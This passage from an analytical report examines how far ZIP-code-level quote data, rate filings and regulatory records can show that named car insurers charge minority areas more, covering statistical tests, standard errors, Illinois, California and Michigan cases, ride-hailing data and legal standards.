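| Metropolitan Property and Casualty | 0.356 | 0.033 | 0.092 | 0.26 | 12.5% | Yes |
| USAA Casualty | 0.090 | 0.008 | 0.094 | 0.07 | 11.5% | Yes |
| State Farm Mutual | 0.222 | 0.020 | 0.092 | 0.28 | 7.4% | No |
| Garrison | 0.087 | 0.008 | 0.092 | 0.10 | 7.8% | No |

The first test measures *β*, and the second measures about 0.092 times *β*, so in these ZIP codes a company with a price gap at a given average loss must also show a shift in *φ*. The 34 significant shifts therefore add no evidence for the 34 price gaps.

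The 10% rule adds a comparison between the shift and the size of *φ*. In effect, it flags a company whose *β* is more than about 1.08 times its *φ*. A company can exceed that level because its racial gap is large or because its quotes barely respond to average loss. USAA Casualty's gap of 9.5% is one of the smallest, but the company was flagged because its *φ* is only 0.07. State Farm Mutual has a gap of 24.8% but wasn't flagged, because its quotes rise much more steeply with average loss.

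A flag can show that the auditor's risk measure and the minority label overlap, but it does not identify a variable that the company uses. The company may set its location factors from its own records instead of the pooled losses used here. To find a proxy inside the pricing rule, an auditor would need the variables in that rule.

Colorado's draft does test the insurer's own variables, but it sets no threshold for how much a coefficient must change. Once an insurer reaches that stage, the draft treats any change in the coefficient of an outside data source, such as a credit score, as unfair discrimination. The American Academy of Actuaries objected that adding variables to a regression often changes the coefficients already in it. The formula above shows that adding race leaves a variable's coefficient exactly the same only if race has a coefficient of zero or the variable is unrelated to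 race after accounting for the others. Real data will almost never satisfy either condition exactly, so the test needs some threshold, though the Academy didn't suggest one.

### ZIP codes that share a price

Robust standard errors allow prices to vary more in some ZIP codes than in others, but Huang and Hooker still assume that each ZIP code is an independent observation. If an insurer applies one location factor to eight ZIP codes, the auditor counts a single pricing decision eight times.

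The usual remedy is clustering, which allows residuals to be related within a group of ZIP codes, such as a rating territory, and treats the groups as independent. If every group has *m* ZIP codes, the standard error grows by a factor of roughly

*√[1 + (m − 1) × ρₓ × ρₑ]*

where *ρₓ* is how strongly minority labels are correlated within a group and *ρₑ* is the same for residuals. If all eight ZIP codes in each territory have the same label and the same residual, the factor is √8, or about 2.8. A standard error of $5.98 becomes about $17. If labels are no more alike within territories than between them, clustering makes little difference.

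Chicago is an extreme case because the whole city is one territory for bodily injury coverage. For this reason, Ritov and colleagues left it out of their test of Illinois quotes. Huang and Hooker use a Chicago indicator to adjust for the city's average price level, but they still calculate standard errors as if each Chicago ZIP code were separate evidence. Outside Chicago, an auditor could look for ZIP codes where a company gives identical quotes, since the company probably uses the same location factors for them.

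Whether to cluster also depends on the question. In *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?*, Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2017) argue that correlated residuals aren't enough reason to cluster. They say clustering is appropriate when the sample leaves out whole groups in the population, or when whole groups receive the treatment under study together. An auditor who only wants to describe a complete set of quotes has no sampling error to correct. But to test whether a company's location decisions are systematically related to race, the auditor should count decisions, and there may be far fewer than 923.

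### Neighbors that resemble each other

Dependence also arises because neighboring places share a labor market, a local government and many features that no control captures, as *Spatial Dependence in the Self-Response* (2026) explains for census tracts. If a regression underestimates the price in one ZIP code, it will probably underestimate the price next door as well. When neighboring errors are related like this but unrelated to the controls, the estimated gap is still right on average, but its standard error is too small.

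An auditor can use Moran's I to check whether nearby ZIP codes have similar residuals. A common correction, introduced by Conley in 1999, adds the products of residuals from pairs of ZIP codes to the robust formula for standard errors. Closer pairs usually count more, and pairs beyond a chosen distance don't count. If that distance is zero, no pairs count and the result is the ordinary robust formula.

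Lehner (2026), in *Bandwidth Selection for Spatial HAC Standard Errors*, found that standard errors rise and then fall as the distance limit grows. A limit that is too long therefore understates them, as does one that is too short, although researchers have often assumed that a longer limit is more cautious. He proposes setting the limit at the distance where the covariance of the residuals first reaches zero.

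Distance may also be the wrong measure of how similar two places are. *Using Multiple Outcomes to Adjust Standard Errors for Spatial Correlation* (DellaVigna, Imbens and colleagues, 2025) compared 50 economic and social statistics across 3,060 US counties. San Francisco resembled Los Angeles and New York more than it resembled less populated places, while rural Modoc County, California, had more in common with distant parts of North Dakota than with California's cities.

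They then simulated data with these patterns and no true effect. Robust standard errors averaged half their correct size, and tests at the 5% level found an effect 34% of the time. Clustering by state reduced that only to 29%. They recommend using many outcomes for the same places to estimate which pairs of places are correlated, and then allowing for dependence between those pairs. The Illinois data contain quotes from 34 companies for the same ZIP codes, although companies that share a rating plan add little new information.

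Huang and Hooker's published standard errors let readers calculate how much dependence would change their verdicts. If every standard error were twice as large, as in the county simulation, all 34 companies would still fail the 5% limit, though Garrison would fail only narrowly. If they were three times as large, Garrison, USAA Casualty and United Services Automobile Association would move to "insufficient information", and the other 31 would still fail.

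## What ZIP code data show about a named company

A critic who finds higher prices in minority ZIP codes may want to say that a particular insurer discriminates. That accusation combines several claims, and each one needs different data:

| Claim about the company | Data needed |
|---|---|
| Its quotes are higher in minority areas | The company's test quotes and the racial make-up of each area |
| Its costs don't explain the difference | The company's own claims and expenses in each area |
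| Its minority customers pay more than its white customers | Actual bills, with each customer's race recorded or imputed |
| A particular pricing rule causes the difference | The company's rating manual, territory map and pricing models |
| The law forbids it | Whatever the statute requires, which may include proof of intent |

ProPublica had test quotes for each company and obtained rating manuals from S&P Global, a data provider. Its only cost data were the pooled losses of many insurers, and it had no customers' bills. Its study therefore supports the claim about quotes much better than the claims about costs or what customers paid.

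### The same company in Illinois and in Chicago

ProPublica compared ZIP codes with similar losses and found that 33 of 34 Illinois companies had a ratio above 1.10, meaning their quotes were more than 10% higher in minority areas. When ProPublica repeated the comparison using only ZIP codes in Chicago, eight companies had a ratio that high.

Chicago needed its own comparison because of the 1972 law on bodily injury coverage. The statute, Illinois General Assembly's *215 ILCS 5/155.17*, bars insurers from basing those rates on "divisions or districts" within any municipality of at least two million people. Chicago is the only one in the state. Insurers can still vary the property damage part of the price by neighborhood, and some do so much more than others:

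| Company | Ratio in Illinois | Ratio in Chicago |
|---|---|---|
| American Family Mutual | 1.195 | 1.000 |
| State Farm Mutual | 1.190 | 0.995 |
| Allstate Indemnity | 1.420 | 1.015 |
| Farmers Automobile | 2.097 | 1.051 |
| Progressive Northern | 1.210 | 1.153 |
| Geico General | 1.210 | 1.189 |

American Family's quotes didn't vary among Chicago's non-minority ZIP codes, and the average quote in the minority ones was the same. Its statewide gap of 19.5% must therefore come from comparing Chicago with places outside it, or those places with each other, rather than from differences between Chicago neighborhoods. ProPublica notes on its interactive map, *Chicago Area Disparities in Car Insurance Premiums*, that many insurers charge one price throughout Chicago but quote more there than in suburbs with similar risk.

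The one-price law can produce such a gap even if a company prices accurately. Suppose expected claims are $200 per car in half of Chicago and $280 in the other half, and the company has to charge $240 in both. Outside the city it charges exactly the expected claims. Drivers in a Chicago ZIP code with claims of $200 pay 20% more than drivers in a suburb with the same claims, while those in a ZIP code with claims of $280 pay 14% less than drivers in a similar suburb. If most of the city's minority ZIP codes are in the half with lower claims, the statewide comparison will show a surcharge on minority areas, even though drivers in white neighborhoods in that half pay it too.

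The statewide figure can still be relevant to racial disparities. If American Family's Chicago price is too high for the city's risk, all its customers there overpay, and this affects minority residents of Illinois disproportionately because they are more likely than white residents to live in Chicago. But the 19.5% is not evidence that the company charges more in Chicago's Black neighborhoods than in its white ones.

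The city boundary doesn't seem to explain State Farm Mutual's gap. Huang and Hooker's reanalysis controlled for the boundary and still found quotes 24.8% higher in minority ZIP codes. The company's quotes hardly differ by race within Chicago, so the gap must come mainly from minority ZIP codes elsewhere in Illinois.

The size of a company's gap can also depend heavily on the method. By ProPublica's ratio, Farmers Automobile's quotes were more than twice as high in risky minority ZIP codes. Huang and Hooker estimated a gap of 34% from the same quotes. ProPublica looked only at ZIP codes with high losses, while Huang and Hooker used all ZIP codes and adjusted for Chicago. Neither figure is a good estimate of how far the company's prices exceed its costs, because average loss explained only 1% to 3% of the variation in its quotes in ProPublica's models.

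The evidence about Geico is more direct, because it includes price differences between neighborhoods in the same city. Julia Angwin, who led ProPublica's study, described two Geico customers to state legislators at a meeting of NCOIL, an association of legislators who work on insurance, according to the minutes of its *Special Committee on Race in Insurance Underwriting* (2021). One lived in a heavily Black neighborhood on Chicago's West Side, had no accidents and paid $190 a month. The other lived near Wrigley Field, had been in an accident and paid $55.

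Two customers' bills can differ for many reasons, but the base rates in Geico's filing do not depend on who the customer is. The property damage rate was about twice as high in one of these ZIP codes as in the other, while Angwin said that insurers' payouts in the two places differed by only $12 over three years. This is good evidence that Geico's location factor didn't follow the market's losses there, but the pooled figures don't show whether it followed Geico's own losses.

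### Companies that share a rating plan

The 34 Illinois companies belong to 15 corporate groups, and some have identical results. Geico General and Government Employees Insurance Company both have ratios of 1.210 in the state and 1.189 in Chicago, and their quotes fit ProPublica's curves equally well. They almost certainly use the same location factors. The two State Farm companies also have the same ratio statewide. Counting groups instead of companies gives a better idea of how many separate pricing decisions the study found:

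| Place | Companies with a gap above 10% | Groups with at least one such company |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois | 33 of 34 | 15 of 15 |
| Chicago | 8 of 34 | 4 of 15 |
| Missouri | 21 of 25 | 11 of 12 |
| Texas | 9 of 18 | 4 of 8 |
| California | 8 of 21 | 3 of 9 |

Double counting doesn't explain the Illinois result, since every group there has at least one company above 10%. But it makes the evidence from California and Chicago weaker than the company counts suggest.

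A critic can't safely treat a group as one company. The four Metropolitan companies have statewide ratios from 1.327 to 1.550. In Chicago, one has a ratio of 1.152 and the other three have ratios between 1.002 and 1.044. An article that accused "Metropolitan" of charging more in Chicago's minority neighborhoods would be right about one company and mostly wrong about the other three.

Results for the same company also change from state to state. Allstate Indemnity has a ratio of 1.420 in Illinois and 0.981 in California. The USAA companies' ratios are higher in California (about 1.18 to 1.19) than in Missouri (0.99 to 1.04). A national policy of charging minority areas more would not easily explain why the gap disappears in some states. Differences in state rules and in the insurers' filings in each state are more likely explanations.

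Looking at companies one at a time can also hide a gap. Suppose a group has one company that charges $1,000 everywhere and another that charges $1,300 everywhere. Each has a ratio of 1.000. If the group places 30% of its white customers and 50% of its minority customers in the more expensive company, white customers pay $1,090 on average and minority customers pay $1,150. An auditor would need to know how the group assigns customers to its companies, which test quotes from each company don't show.

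### A company's own losses

A company's claims in a ZIP code may differ from the market's. It may attract safer drivers there, settle claims differently or have too few customers for a reliable average. ProPublica argued that such differences were unlikely to produce a consistent pattern of higher prices in minority areas. That argument is reasonable for a pattern across dozens of companies, but it gives much less support to a claim about a single company, which could be the exception.

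ProPublica was able to check one insurer, Nationwide, which had disclosed its own losses by ZIP code in a 2015 California filing. The correlation between those losses and the state's figures was 0.43, so the state's figures account for only about 18% (0.43 squared) of the variation in Nationwide's. When ProPublica used Nationwide's losses instead of the state's, the gap for Nationwide's subsidiary Allied rose from 14% to 21%.

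So the pooled losses hadn't created the gap in this case. But the increase doesn't prove that Allied was overcharging by more than ProPublica first thought. One insurer has fewer claims in a ZIP code than the whole market, so its average loss there depends more on luck. Matching ZIP codes on that average leaves some real differences in risk.

Suppose a company's prices follow true risk exactly and are $50 higher on average in minority ZIP codes. If luck accounts for 40% of the variation in recorded losses within each kind of ZIP code, prices will still be about $20 higher (0.4 × 50) in minority ZIP codes than in other ZIP codes with the same recorded losses. Comparing Nationwide's prices with its expected losses, adjusted for ZIP codes with few claims, would be a fairer test than comparing them with its raw claims.

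The industry has figures that point the other way. California's insurance department applied a modified version of ProPublica's method to insurers' filings, and Lynch quoted two of its results to NCOIL with the companies' names removed:

| Insurer | Extra charged in underserved areas | Extra losses in underserved areas |
|---|---|---|
| First unnamed insurer | 25% | 40% |
| Second unnamed insurer | 25% | 27% |

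Lynch presented both as cases where higher prices matched higher claims. The figures for the first insurer support him well. The second result is less clear because selling and administering a policy adds a flat cost. If that cost is $100 and claims are $200 per car outside underserved areas, claims inside them are $254. The fair prices are then $300 and $354, a difference of 18%. An insurer that charged 25% more would collect about $21 too much from each driver in an underserved area. Under the same assumptions, the first insurer's fair difference would be about 27%, slightly more than it charged.

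These results come from individual companies' filings, so they are more relevant to a named company than pooled losses are. But an industry representative chose them, and results for two insurers can't show that the others did nothing wrong. The two insurers aren't named, so nobody outside the department can compare their results with ProPublica's ratios for the same companies. As in Missouri, the regulator's averages and ProPublica's ratios could both be right.

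Pooled loss ratios, like those from the Missouri Department of Insurance, can't rule out overcharging by a single company either. Suppose ten insurers of equal size operate in heavily minority areas. Nine have a loss ratio of 70%, and the tenth overcharges, so its ratio is only 50%. The pooled ratio is 68%, which still looks better for drivers than the 62.5% in Missouri's whitest ZIP codes.

### What happened in California

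The eight California companies with gaps above 10% belonged to Liberty Mutual, Nationwide and USAA. Liberty Mutual Fire had the largest, at about 33%. After ProPublica published its results in April 2017, a dozen advocacy groups asked the state's insurance commissioner, Dave Jones, for a full investigation. Consumer Watchdog, which campaigns on insurance prices in the state, wanted his department to make insurers submit their risk data by ZIP code. The department had the power to require these data, which outside auditors couldn't get.

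Jones opened an investigation. In May, Public Advocates' *Commissioner Jones Follow Up Letter 5-24-17* (2017) welcomed the investigation but objected that the department was working "behind closed doors" and keeping the data private.

By September the department had required Nationwide and USAA to change their rates, according to the ProPublica story that Consumer Watchdog reprinted. California insurers can rely on their own figures for a ZIP code only if they have enough claims there. Otherwise they must combine their data with the state's, and if the combined data are still insufficient, they may group neighboring ZIP codes. Ken Allen, a deputy commissioner, said that Nationwide had made a "procedural error" in using the grouping rule. The department made it rely more on the state's estimates of risk. USAA had failed to use the state's updated figures where its own data were insufficient.

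The department said the changes would largely erase the gaps ProPublica had found in the two companies' prices. Allen couldn't say how much any customer's premium would change, because the corrections were complex and took effect with a general rate increase. An outside auditor comparing quotes from before and after would have the same difficulty.

Nationwide denied any connection between its new rates and ProPublica's "unsubstantiated findings", although its filing included quotes it had given the department for the "ProPublica risk example". USAA said it had finished months of calculations before the state published new figures, and that the department had approved the original filing.

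California's follow-up is the best evidence that an area-level audit can find a real fault in a named company's pricing. The department confirmed that the gaps ProPublica had found were linked to misuse of the grouping rule, a link that quotes alone could not have shown. But it didn't report what Nationwide's or USAA's customers of different races had paid, and it chose not to examine past rates.

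Advocates described the outcome more strongly than the regulators did. The regulators had described corrections to two rate filings, but Consumer Watchdog's *California Dept. of Insurance Says It Has Stopped Overcharges Exposed by ProPublica* says the department ordered both companies not to charge drivers in minority neighborhoods more than similar drivers in white ones. Consumer Watchdog also complained that the department hadn't published its results, sought refunds or said how it would prevent other companies from doing the same.

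Liberty Mutual, which had the largest gap at 33%, was still under investigation in September 2017. The gap was a good reason to investigate, but it doesn't show what the investigators would find in the company's filing. Regulators in Illinois, Missouri and Texas didn't answer when ProPublica asked whether they had taken any action.

### Ride-hailing records without company names

Chicago's public records of ride-hailing trips contain the prices of an enormous number of actual trips, but they don't show which company set each price.

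Chicago requires ride-hailing companies to report their trips and fares, and it has published records starting from November 2018. The companies include Uber, Lyft and Via, and the city removed sensitive information to protect the privacy of drivers, riders and companies (*Smart Cities Dive*). In the current data, the city rounds times to the nearest 15 minutes and fares to the nearest $2.50, and sometimes withholds the census tract (City of Chicago, *Transportation Network Providers*).

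*Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), a survey of data that fairness researchers use, lists geography as the only sensitive feature in these trip records. A researcher studying race therefore has to label trips by the areas where they start or end. The label may not describe the passenger, who could be visiting a friend or going home from work.

Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Fairness in Black-box Algorithmic Markets*, used more than 81 million of these trips to find out whether ride-hailing costs more than taking a taxi. Since nobody takes the same trip by both ride-hailing and taxi, they fitted a regression that predicts a ride-hailing fare from distance, duration, time and location. They then used it to predict what 5.8 million taxi trips would have cost through a ride-hailing app.

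For about 15% of the taxi trips, the predicted ride-hailing fare was clearly below the taxi fare, and for fewer than 1% it was clearly above. The researchers found too little evidence to say that ride-hailing cost more on average. Their regression explained 70% of the variation in fares, with a typical error of about $5. It can't reproduce any one company's pricing, because it fits a single pricing rule to all the companies. If Uber charged $20 for a trip and Lyft charged $16, a regression that fitted perfectly would predict a price between the two, which neither company charges.

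Pooling the companies' trips can also create or hide differences between neighborhoods. Suppose Uber charges $20 and Lyft charges $16 everywhere, but Uber has 75% of the trips on the South Side and 50% on the North Side. The average fare is $19 on the South Side and $18 on the North Side, although neither company varies its fare by neighborhood. Now suppose each company has half the trips in both areas. If Lyft charges $2 more on the South Side and Uber charges $2 less there, the average fare is $18 in both areas, although both companies vary their fares by neighborhood.

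Studies have nonetheless found price differences between parts of the city. Liu and colleagues cite 2021 research by Pandey and Caliskan as evidence of price discrimination between neighborhoods. *Uncovering Disparities in Rideshare Drivers Earning and Work Patterns* (2025) compared seven regions of Chicago and found that by 2023 trips cost substantially less on the South Side and the far southern sides than elsewhere. The difference had been much smaller in 2019. The study suggests changes in the pricing models were partly responsible.

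The lower costs could be good for passengers in those areas and bad for drivers, which is the study's concern. Average costs also depend on how far people travel. The result describes the ride-hailing market as a whole, so attributing it to Uber or Lyft would be a mistake. To study either company, an auditor could request prices from its app for the same trips at the same times, or persuade the city to release trip records that name the company.

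### What a legal claim must prove

Even a well-supported finding about one company doesn't settle whether it broke the law, because different legal claims require different proof. A disparate-treatment claim requires proof that the company treated people differently because of race, which includes choosing a substitute for race in order to get the same result. ZIP code data can support such a claim if the company's prices follow race closely and its costs don't. But the company may have had another motive, such as charging more where it has few competitors, so a critic would usually want internal messages or records showing why it drew its territories that way.

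Ruling out other explanations supports a claim of intent but can't prove it alone. For example, ProPublica pointed out in its reply in Insurance Journal that gaps persisted in affluent minority neighborhoods. This is evidence that insurers weren't simply charging poor areas more, but it doesn't rule out weak competition as an explanation.

A disparate-impact claim follows the three steps described earlier and doesn't require proof of intent. In *Inclusive Communities*, a 2015 housing case, the Supreme Court added that a statistical disparity isn't enough and that the plaintiff must identify a policy that causes it. The policy being challenged determines which comparison matters. A challenge to how American Family prices Chicago relative to the rest of Illinois could use the statewide gap, but a challenge to its prices within Chicago would have no gap to cite.

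Insurers and their critics also disagree about what counts as proxy discrimination. David Eckles, an insurance economist, told NCOIL that it requires a company to intentionally use a factor as a substitute for a protected trait. He said disparate impact, by contrast, can be an unfortunate result of accurate pricing, as when life insurance costs older people more because they are more likely to die. By his definition, an insurer that knows a factor tracks race, but uses it only because it predicts losses, hasn't committed proxy discrimination. An area-level audit could find the same gap whether or not the insurer intended to use the factor as a substitute for race.

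A case against a company is easier to make when its pricing rule is public. Angwin also told NCOIL about a Maryland filing in which Allstate described how a "retention model" would change every customer's price. Her team at The Markup worked out that people already paying $1,900 or more would get much larger increases, apparently because Allstate assumed they cared less about price. The larger increases would have disproportionately affected non-white communities, among others. A critic could identify the rule and explain why it had little to do with driving, but would still need data on customers' race to measure the effect on people rather than communities.

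A Canadian case depended on whether an insurer had a practical alternative to pricing by age, sex and marital status. Bates, a single man under 25, complained that the insurer Zurich charged him more because of these traits, and Zurich admitted that it did. In 1992 five of the seven Supreme Court judges accepted Zurich's defense that it had no practical alternative at the time. The other two disagreed because insurers already priced policies for drivers over 25 without discriminating in these ways. Daniel Strigberger, a lawyer who described the case to NCOIL, expects the question to return now that insurers can measure how individuals drive.

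In the United States, the legal claims available depend on the product. The Fair Housing Act allows disparate-impact claims, and some federal appeals courts have applied it to home insurance. No equivalent federal law covers car insurance. The Civil Rights Act of 1866 forbids racial discrimination in contracts, but the Supreme Court has interpreted it to cover only intentional discrimination. Federal agencies have also moved away from disparate impact. An April 2025 executive order, issued a year before the CFPB's rule on credit, directed them to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority.

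That leaves car insurance mainly to the states, which usually apply an actuarial test of whether prices reflect expected costs. A critic can win under that test without knowing any customer's race, but needs good evidence of the company's costs. Colorado's 2021 law goes further by barring insurers from using outside consumer data that correlate with race and produce worse outcomes for a racial group than the underlying insurance practice, including losses and costs, can reasonably justify. By mid-2026, though, the state still had no quantitative test for whether a car insurer had broken this rule.

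Illinois's 1972 statute is much easier to enforce, because a regulator needs no data on race or losses to check whether a company's bodily injury rates vary within Chicago. But the statute doesn't limit how much more a company charges in Chicago than in the suburbs, which is one of the comparisons that go into American Family's statewide gap.

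## Data and designs that support stronger conclusions

Auditors can fill some of the gaps that test quotes and census figures leave. They can compare quotes for neighbors with little more than a web browser, but to get data on a company's own losses they usually need a regulator with the power to demand it.

### Neighbors on opposite sides of a line

ZIP codes can differ in traffic, crime and many other factors, and an auditor can never be sure of having adjusted for all of them. Houses on the same street differ much less, so if a territory line runs between two of them and the same test customer gets a higher quote on one side, the line almost certainly explains the difference.

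To call that difference unjustified, the auditor has to assume that the cost of insuring the customer doesn't jump at the line. This assumption is reasonable when the line follows an ordinary street, because drivers on both sides use the same roads. It is less reasonable when the line is also a city limit, since policing or road repair may change there too.

The Consumer Federation of America's *Auto Insurers Often Charge Identical Neighbors Considerably Higher Premiums* (2018) reports a test of this kind in ten cities. The researchers collected online car insurance quotes for pairs of addresses within 100 yards of each other but in different ZIP codes. The customer was a 30-year-old single woman with a perfect driving record who rented her home, worked as a bank teller and drove a 2008 Toyota Camry.

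On average, she paid $410 a year more (about 23%) in the poorer ZIP code of each pair. Those ZIP codes were 29% white on average, and the cheaper ones were 72% white. Five of the six companies charged her substantially more there:

| Company | Average extra charge in the poorer ZIP code |
|---|---|
| Farmers | $734 (31%) |
| Allstate | $661 (28%) |
| Nationwide | $373 (22%) |
| Geico | $315 (30%) |
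| Progressive | $253 (23%) |

The sixth insurer, Liberty Mutual, charged nearly the same on both sides of the ZIP code line except in Columbus and Detroit. The gaps were 62% in Detroit and 43% in Trenton. In both cities the ZIP code line was also the city limit, so the assumption about risk is weakest there.

In every pair, the more expensive ZIP code was poorer and less white, so the test can't separate race from income. The racial figures also describe whole ZIP codes, and the people living within 100 yards of the line may be much more alike. The press release doesn't describe how the researchers picked the ten pairs, so the 23% may not be typical of other ZIP code lines.

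The test also can't show why prices change at the line. Suppose expected claims rise evenly from $200 a year at the western edge of a city to $300 at the eastern edge. An insurer splits the city down the middle and charges each half its average, $225 in the west and $275 in the east. Two neighbors on opposite sides of the line both have expected claims of $250, but the eastern neighbor pays 22% more. That neighbor is overcharged by $25, even though the eastern half as a whole pays exactly its expected claims. An insurer that raised the eastern price because of residents' race could produce the same gap at the line.

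The Consumer Federation of America suspected that marketing decisions explained the price gaps between ZIP codes, because the gaps varied so much from company to company. In Minneapolis, for example, four companies charged an average of $602 more in the poorer ZIP code, while Liberty Mutual charged the same in both. This variation shows that companies can avoid large gaps. But a company that puts both addresses in one large territory will charge the same price at both, whatever its motives.

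The federation asked regulators to make insurers smooth their prices across such lines. In the invented city, both neighbors would then pay $250, but the eastern half would still pay $50 more on average. A surcharge that rose gradually with an area's minority share would not produce a jump either, so a company that passes this test may still charge minority areas more than their risk warrants.

Anyone can run a test like this if insurers will give the quotes. State Farm's website didn't provide enough information for the study, and only two companies gave online quotes in Detroit. The Markup cites a specialist at an insurance comparison site who says many insurers' websites give quotes only for an address where the customer lives.

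### Reading the pricing rules in Michigan

Insurers' rate filings show how location affects prices throughout a state, so an auditor who can read them doesn't have to infer the rule from a few quotes. The news sites The Markup and Outlier Media used Michigan's filings this way in 2024, after the state had tried to stop insurers from pricing by ZIP code.

A 2019 Michigan law bars car insurers from setting rates by a customer's "postal zone", sex, marital status, homeownership, education, occupation or credit score. But it lets them group risks "by territory". Journalists went through more than 52,000 pages of filings from the state's seven largest car insurers to see what had changed.

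The Markup's *How We Investigated Car Insurance Loopholes in Michigan* explains the method. Some insurers apply a location factor to the base rate, and others build location into the base rate itself. The journalists kept only the parts that depend on location and calculated

*location effect = location-based rate in a territory / median location-based rate across the insurer's territories*

If the location-based rate is $900 in one territory and the median is $600, the location effect is 1.5, or 50% above the median. The journalists then matched territories to census figures on race for five of the insurers, but not for Auto-Owners and Progressive, whose maps didn't reliably fit any census boundaries.

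For each insurer, they looked at who lived in the fifth of territories with the highest location effects:

| Insurer | Areas used before the ban | Areas used after | All residents in the most expensive fifth | Black residents | White residents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allstate | ZIP codes | 78,015 grid squares | 34% | 69% | 28% |
| Auto Club | Counties | Census tracts | 15% | 58% | 7% |
| Citizens | Block groups | Block groups | 15% | 57% | 7% |
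| Liberty Mutual | ZIP codes | 83 counties | 50% | 76% | 41% |
| State Farm | ZIP codes | About 177,000 grid squares | 17% | 62% | Under 10% |

On average, 64% of Black residents live in the most expensive fifth of a company's territories. The companies are hard to compare because the fifths contain equal numbers of territories, not people. Liberty Mutual has the highest figure for Black residents, but half of all the state's residents live in its most expensive counties. The racial pattern is much stronger at Auto Club and Citizens, where Black residents are about eight times as likely as white residents to live in the most expensive fifth.

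The sharpest differences were often along 8 Mile Road, Detroit's northern boundary. State Farm's location effects just south of the road averaged about 40% higher than those just north of it. The southern territories were 88% Black and the northern ones 50%.

Other comparisons suggest that a block's racial make-up doesn't fully explain the price differences. Detroit's Greenfield neighborhood and a neighborhood across the road in Oak Park are both more than 80% Black and have similar incomes. State Farm's location effect was more than three times the state median in Greenfield and more than twice the median in Oak Park. Auto Club's location effect was about the state median in one Detroit territory that is 86% Black, but nearly three times the median in four neighboring territories. The Markup couldn't explain that exception.

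Because insurers and the state regulator pointed to population density, the journalists looked only at the densest fifth of each insurer's territories. Black residents there were still more likely to face the highest location effects, by an average of 38 percentage points. The journalists also recalculated the figures without coverage for theft and break-ins, which barely changed the average share of Black residents in the most expensive fifth (65% instead of 64%). These checks make density and car crime less convincing as complete explanations, but territories in the same density group can still differ in crash numbers and injury costs.

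The investigation didn't compare prices with losses, which is its main weakness as evidence of overcharging. A spokesperson for the Michigan regulator objected that insurance rates are based on losses and said insurers include them in their filings. If so, another auditor could use the same filings to check whether each company's location factors follow its own losses. The regulator approved all the filings, but outsiders can't tell from that how closely prices match losses.

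The parent company of Citizens raised a different objection, that city customers drive fewer miles and get lower premiums for it, so actual bills differ less than location effects do. This is a fair point about what people pay, but it doesn't change how much the location factor adds to a given driver's price.

### What the ban on ZIP codes changed

Allstate's new map shows how a company can stop using a variable but keep its effect. The company replaced ZIP codes with grid squares but calculated the rate for each square from the old ZIP code rates, weighted by land area. It said this would avoid large changes in customers' premiums. Of the places where the location effect rose by at least 10% between neighboring squares, 84% were along the boundaries of ZCTAs, the census version of ZIP codes.

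Companies that use areas smaller than ZIP codes can follow racial boundaries more closely. Auto Club, which moved from counties to census tracts, had the strongest relationship between race and location effect, along with Citizens. Liberty Mutual moved to larger areas, which removed price differences between neighborhoods in the same county. But Wayne County, which contains Detroit and is about 40% Black, still had the highest location effect of any county.

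The Markup had clear enough records from before the reform to compare prices before and after it at two companies. The share of Black residents living in the most expensive fifth rose from 67% to 69% at Allstate and from 74% to 76% at Liberty Mutual. The share of white residents living there rose much more, from 19% to 28% at Allstate and from 26% to 41% at Liberty Mutual. The Markup concluded that more white residents were paying higher prices at Liberty Mutual than before.

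These figures don't support that conclusion, because the areas changed from ZIP codes to counties at the same time. Liberty Mutual's most expensive fifth of ZIP codes held 34% of the state's residents, while its most expensive fifth of counties holds 50%. A resident can therefore end up in the top fifth without any change in price. To measure the law's effect, an auditor would have to apply the old and new rules to the same addresses and compare the results.

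Banning all location factors wouldn't necessarily close a racial gap, because other rating factors can also produce one. Washington, DC, doesn't let insurers price by territory. According to The Markup, a study by the city's regulator found that Black policyholders typically still paid more than white ones and tended to cost insurers more in claims.

Michigan's ban on credit scores removed even less, because none of the seven insurers had used them before the law. The insurers used insurance scores, which draw on much of the same financial history and which the law still allows.

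Territorial pricing was still legal in Michigan when Bankrate, a personal finance site, later reviewed the reform. State senators have since worked on other parts of insurance pricing, and in June 2026 a committee advanced a bill requiring premium cuts of at least 10% (Insurance Journal, *APCIA Tells Michigan Senate to Oppose Bill Mandating Auto Rate Reductions*, 2026). If insurers cut every price by the same percentage, Detroit drivers would save money, but the percentage gap with the suburbs would stay the same.

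Michigan Public's *Bill to ban basing insurance rates on consumer behavior heads to state House* (2026) reports that in July the state Senate approved a ban on "price optimization", the use of people's shopping behavior to set their insurance rates. MichiganVotes' *2026 Senate Bill 1013 / Public Act 98* (2026) lists the bill as a public act. Such a ban could stop a company from charging more where customers are less likely to shop around, but it doesn't stop the company from setting rates by territory.

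### Recording customers' race

To find out who pays the prices, an auditor needs actual bills and each customer's race, preferably recorded instead of imputed, because quotes and filings don't show who pays.

The company can ask customers their race, as California requires insurers to do, but customers who answer may differ from those who don't. Suppose minority customers pay $1,200 on average, half of them $1,100 and half $1,300, and every white customer pays $1,150. The true gap is $50. If 60% of the minority customers with cheaper policies answer but only 30% of those with expensive ones do, the minority average among people who answer is about $1,167, and the measured gap is $17. The company knows what everyone paid, so it can detect this problem by comparing the prices paid by people who answered and people who didn't. It can then give more weight to the kinds of customers who rarely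 answer, though this works only if the ones who did answer are typical of their group.

An insurer could also match its customers' bills to a record in which they have already reported their race, such as North Carolina's voter file. Earlier researchers used that file but had to assign each voter the quote for a ZIP code rather than use an actual bill. People who aren't registered to vote would be missing, and the insurer could confuse customers who share a name. The match would also give the insurer a list of its customers' races, which many customers may not want it to have.

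A trusted intermediary can keep the company from learning any individual's race. The company sends customers' prices to an outside organization, which adds each customer's race and returns only the average price for each group. The intermediary has to hold back results for very small groups, because an average for one person reveals that person's race.

Airbnb measures differences between US guests of different perceived races while keeping race separate from their accounts. It launched this system, Project Lighthouse, in 2020 with guidance from civil rights and privacy groups. Fortune (2022) reported that the company judged race from first names and profile photos. Airbnb says in *Fighting discrimination and making travel more open to all* (2024) that it analyzes trends in aggregate and doesn't connect perceived race to specific people or accounts. Fortune described the project as an in-house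 initiative, so it is a better example of separating data inside a company than of using an independent intermediary.

The project measures how often guests get a confirmed reservation after clicking "Reserve". Airbnb's *2024 Project Lighthouse Update* (2024) gives these results:

| | 2021 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Guests perceived to be Black | 91.4% | 94.8% |
| Guests perceived to be white | 94.1% | 96.2% |
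| Difference | 2.7 points | 1.4 points |

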